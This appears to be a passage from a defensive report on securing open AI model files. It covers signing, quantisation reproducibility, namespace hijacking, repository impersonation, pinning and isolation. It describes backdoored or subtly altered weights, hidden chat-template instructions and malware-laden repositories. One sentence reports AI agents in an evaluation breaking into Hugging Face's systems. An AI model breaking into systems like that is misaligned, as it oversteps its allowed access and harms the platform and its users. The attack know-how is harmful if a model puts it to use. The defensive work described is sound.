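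Signatures are most useful for files that pass through several hands. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a hub's security controls don't protect copies on mirrors, company proxies and machines without an internet connection. A signature remains valid on these copies, and it would reveal changes made by someone who broke into the hub. AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which OpenAI confirmed in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models.

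### Signing a model step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format the software uses.

The publisher's program hashes every file in the model, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. It lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*, which it then signs. It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file next to the model, so the method works with any weight format.

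Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Here is what happens if an attacker tries to change a signed Safetensors repository:

| What the attacker does | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| Edits the chat template | Its hash differs from the one in the manifest |
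| Edits the template and puts the new hash in the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the expected one |
| Adds a Python file | The manifest doesn't list it |

An attacker can sign a malicious file with their own signature, and users can catch this only if they know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the email address that should appear as the signer of its Granite models.

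The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers who sign their releases often cover only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and metadata. Signing and checking the whole release would stop the attack in that paper, but this is rare on open model hubs.

An attacker who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so the publisher can look for signatures it didn't authorise. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

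*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the official guidance of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. Verifying a large model can take a while. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing the data separately after the download added up to 53% to delivery time, while hashing it as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Someone could still change the files between the check and the load. Giving the serving engine read-only access reduces this risk, but another program with write access to the same storage could change them.

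### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, though its instructions still call model signing experimental.

Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the prototype signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. The publisher doesn't have to do anything, but the signature can't reveal changes made between training and upload. For that reason, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

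The largest count of signatures on Hugging Face, from 2023, is in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). It covered 2.02 million commits (saved changes to a repository), of which about 1,240 (0.1%) were signed. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. The site doesn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the others failed. Maven Central, a site for Java software, requires signatures, and publishers there signed 97.1% of files.

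These figures predate the OpenSSF format and count signatures on commits, so they don't show how many models have a signed manifest today. There seems to be no published count for 2026, but the share is probably still very small because few publishers are known to sign.

Perhaps few users check the signatures that do exist. Kliukovkin reports that verification on the serving side "remains manual" and has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used system for serving models on clusters of machines.

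### What a valid signature can't show

A signature shows that someone approved these exact files, but not that the weights are harmless. The signer may have planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software before the company signed it, so customers received a backdoor with a valid signature.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can include test scores in what they sign, which makes them accountable for the scores but doesn't prove the scores are accurate. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for users who verify the signature and know who the signer should be, although CoSAI's guidance claims that it eliminates this risk "completely".

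### Why quantising a model breaks the link to its maker

The developer's signature covers only the files the developer released. Quantising a model or merging an adapter into it changes the weights, so the resulting file has a different hash and the signature doesn't apply to it. CoSAI asks anyone who alters a model to sign the new version, but a volunteer's signature on a GGUF file proves only where the file came from, because a volunteer who planted a backdoor while quantising could also produce a valid signature.

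To confirm that the GGUF file was made from the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. GGUF has no field for the settings used to build the quantisation program, so the files alone couldn't provide all the necessary information. The repositories' description pages could have listed these settings, but none gave them in full, and only 19 named the llama.cpp release.

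The researchers also tried to recreate two quantised files from each of four Qwen repositories whose publisher had released the full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release number. Using only the published description, they matched one of the eight files. After accounting for two missing details, they matched seven on an ordinary x86 computer.

The first detail was each tensor's number type. The publisher had labelled some files Q4_K_M but used a different mixture of types from llama.cpp's standard one. Anyone can read the real types from the GGUF file's tensor table.

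The second was how the quantisation program calculates a × b + c. Some builds round the product before adding c, and others round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the product is first rounded to 5.61, and 0.0088 otherwise. These small differences can change which scale the program picks for a block of weights. A compiler setting makes the builds give the same result, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested, but it was still not the default in llama.cpp in September 2026.

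The importance matrix must also be the original file. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, the values differed slightly, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

A near match isn't enough, because an attacker could hide changes among the differences that honest builds produce. Liu and Tsai estimate that a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights has room for about 2 million small, randomly placed changes if the checker doesn't know which build the publisher used. A targeted attack needs far fewer. They got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes to the numbers for a single token, and their statistical tests didn't detect the changes.

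They propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest listing all the inputs and settings. Other people could then repeat the work and publish whether their results match. Even an exact match wouldn't reveal malicious source weights like those Egashira and colleagues built, because an honest quantisation would reproduce the backdoor.

Many repositories don't identify the model they came from. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model, though some of the rest are original models that have none.

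### When a name leads to someone else's model

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a Unit 42 study, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model under the same two names. Programs that loaded the original by name would then get the new one.

The risk is harder to notice when the owner has moved the model to another account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the old name still seems to work. If an attacker registers the old account name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops, and anyone requesting the old name gets the attacker's version without any interruption.

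Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model under it. In both cases, code in the model gave them access to the machine that loaded it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

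An attacker can also imitate a developer without taking over an old name. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the repository with the password-stealing script, imitated a real OpenAI model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added the instruction to run the script.

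HiddenLayer says the repository's download count was "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and appeared to be automatically generated. A related account offered six more repositories with similar malware, five of which had "GGUF" in their names.

A signature helps against impersonation only if the user insists on the real developer's identity, since an impostor can sign files too.

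### Pinning an exact revision

By default, Transformers loads the latest version of a repository. Each saved version has an identifier, its *commit hash*, calculated from the repository's contents and history. Users can *pin* a model by putting this hash in the `revision` setting, so that Transformers requests only that version.

Pinning keeps a user on the reviewed version of the files, even if the publisher later changes them. A user who had pinned one of the Mir2k models on 25 November would have kept the clean template when the publisher replaced it the next day, although the file would still have contained the hidden Windows program. Pinning also helps when an attacker reuses a model's name, because the new model won't have the old commit hash and the load will fail. A branch name such as `main` gives no such protection, because it normally points to the latest version.

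A pinned model can still be malicious, and it won't receive later fixes. The pin also covers only one repository, so if an adapter refers to a base model, or a configuration file refers to code elsewhere, the user has to pin those separately.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying important models, then keeping private copies so that a deletion or change on the hub doesn't affect them. Kliukovkin proposes storing the expected hash in the server's settings and preventing the server from starting if the downloaded files don't match. This check would also detect if the hub sent the wrong files for a pinned revision.

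### Loading a model in isolation

Hugging Face advises users to test models in virtualised environments separate from their production systems. An isolated environment should have no outgoing network access, no passwords or keys, and no permission to change files outside a temporary folder. The user can download and verify the model elsewhere, then give the isolated program read-only access to it. A server still has to receive requests and return answers, but it rarely needs to open outgoing connections.

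Each restriction blocks a different part of an attack. The malware in the fake OpenAI repository fetched its commands from a public website, so it couldn't have continued without network access. Code that collects keys, like the program ARTEX published, finds little of value if the environment contains no keys. Without write permission, malicious code can't alter other models or install itself permanently.

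In Saraf and Balassiano's two cloud tests, how far their code could reach depended on its permissions. On Google's service, it reached only a dedicated container with limited access. On Microsoft's, it gained all the permissions of the endpoint that served the model, which gave it a way into the customer's wider cloud environment.

Isolation contains some of the four routes of harm better than others:

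| Route | What isolation can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Stealing keys, downloading more malware, changing other files | The code can read conversations on that server and alter the answers |
| Memory errors in the parser | The same damage, if the attacker manages to run code | The server can crash or reveal one user's data to another |
| Hidden instructions in the template | Tool calls that need the network or protected files | False answers, malicious links, commands that a user copies |
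| Altered weights | Tool calls that need the network or protected files | False answers, insecure code |

Isolation is most effective against malicious code and parser flaws. It does little about false answers, because an isolated server must still return the model's answers. An agent is harder to isolate than a chatbot, since it needs some access to files or other systems to be useful.

### A worked case

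Suppose a company wants to run a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights on its laptops to summarise customer complaints. The developer has published signed Safetensors weights, and a volunteer offers a Q4_K_M GGUF version. The team could make the following checks:

| Check | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the original model through the developer's own website | Most imitations of the developer | The volunteer is dishonest or has lost control of the account |
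| Pin the GGUF revision, record its hash and keep a copy | Later changes and reuse of the name | The file was already malicious |
| Verify the developer's signature on the original weights | Changes to the original files since signing | The GGUF file contains different weights |
| Repeat the quantisation and compare the tensor data | Changes that the volunteer made to the weights | The original weights have a backdoor |
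| Compare the chat template with the original and check the GGUF file's length | Added instructions and programs appended to the file | The weights are malicious |
| Load the file in an up-to-date engine, in isolation | Known parser flaws and much of the damage from unknown ones | The model gives harmful answers |
| Test the GGUF version on real complaints and compare it with the original | Misbehaviour that the tests happen to trigger | The trigger isn't in the tests |

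Repeating the quantisation is the hardest check. If the volunteer hasn't published the importance matrix or the build settings, the team can't tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from a harmless difference between computers.

Making its own GGUF file from the signed weights would be simpler for the team, and the volunteer would then have no influence over the weights or the template. The team should still sign the file or record its hash, so that each laptop can confirm it has the right copy. It should also test the quantised version, because even an honest conversion can activate a backdoor in the original weights.

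The team still has to trust the developer. Backdoor detectors might find a problem, but a clean result wouldn't rule one out. If the model only writes summaries and employees can compare them with the original complaints, the remaining risk may be acceptable. If the company later lets the model issue refunds or send emails, it should require an employee to approve those actions, because a hidden trigger in a complaint could cost the company money.
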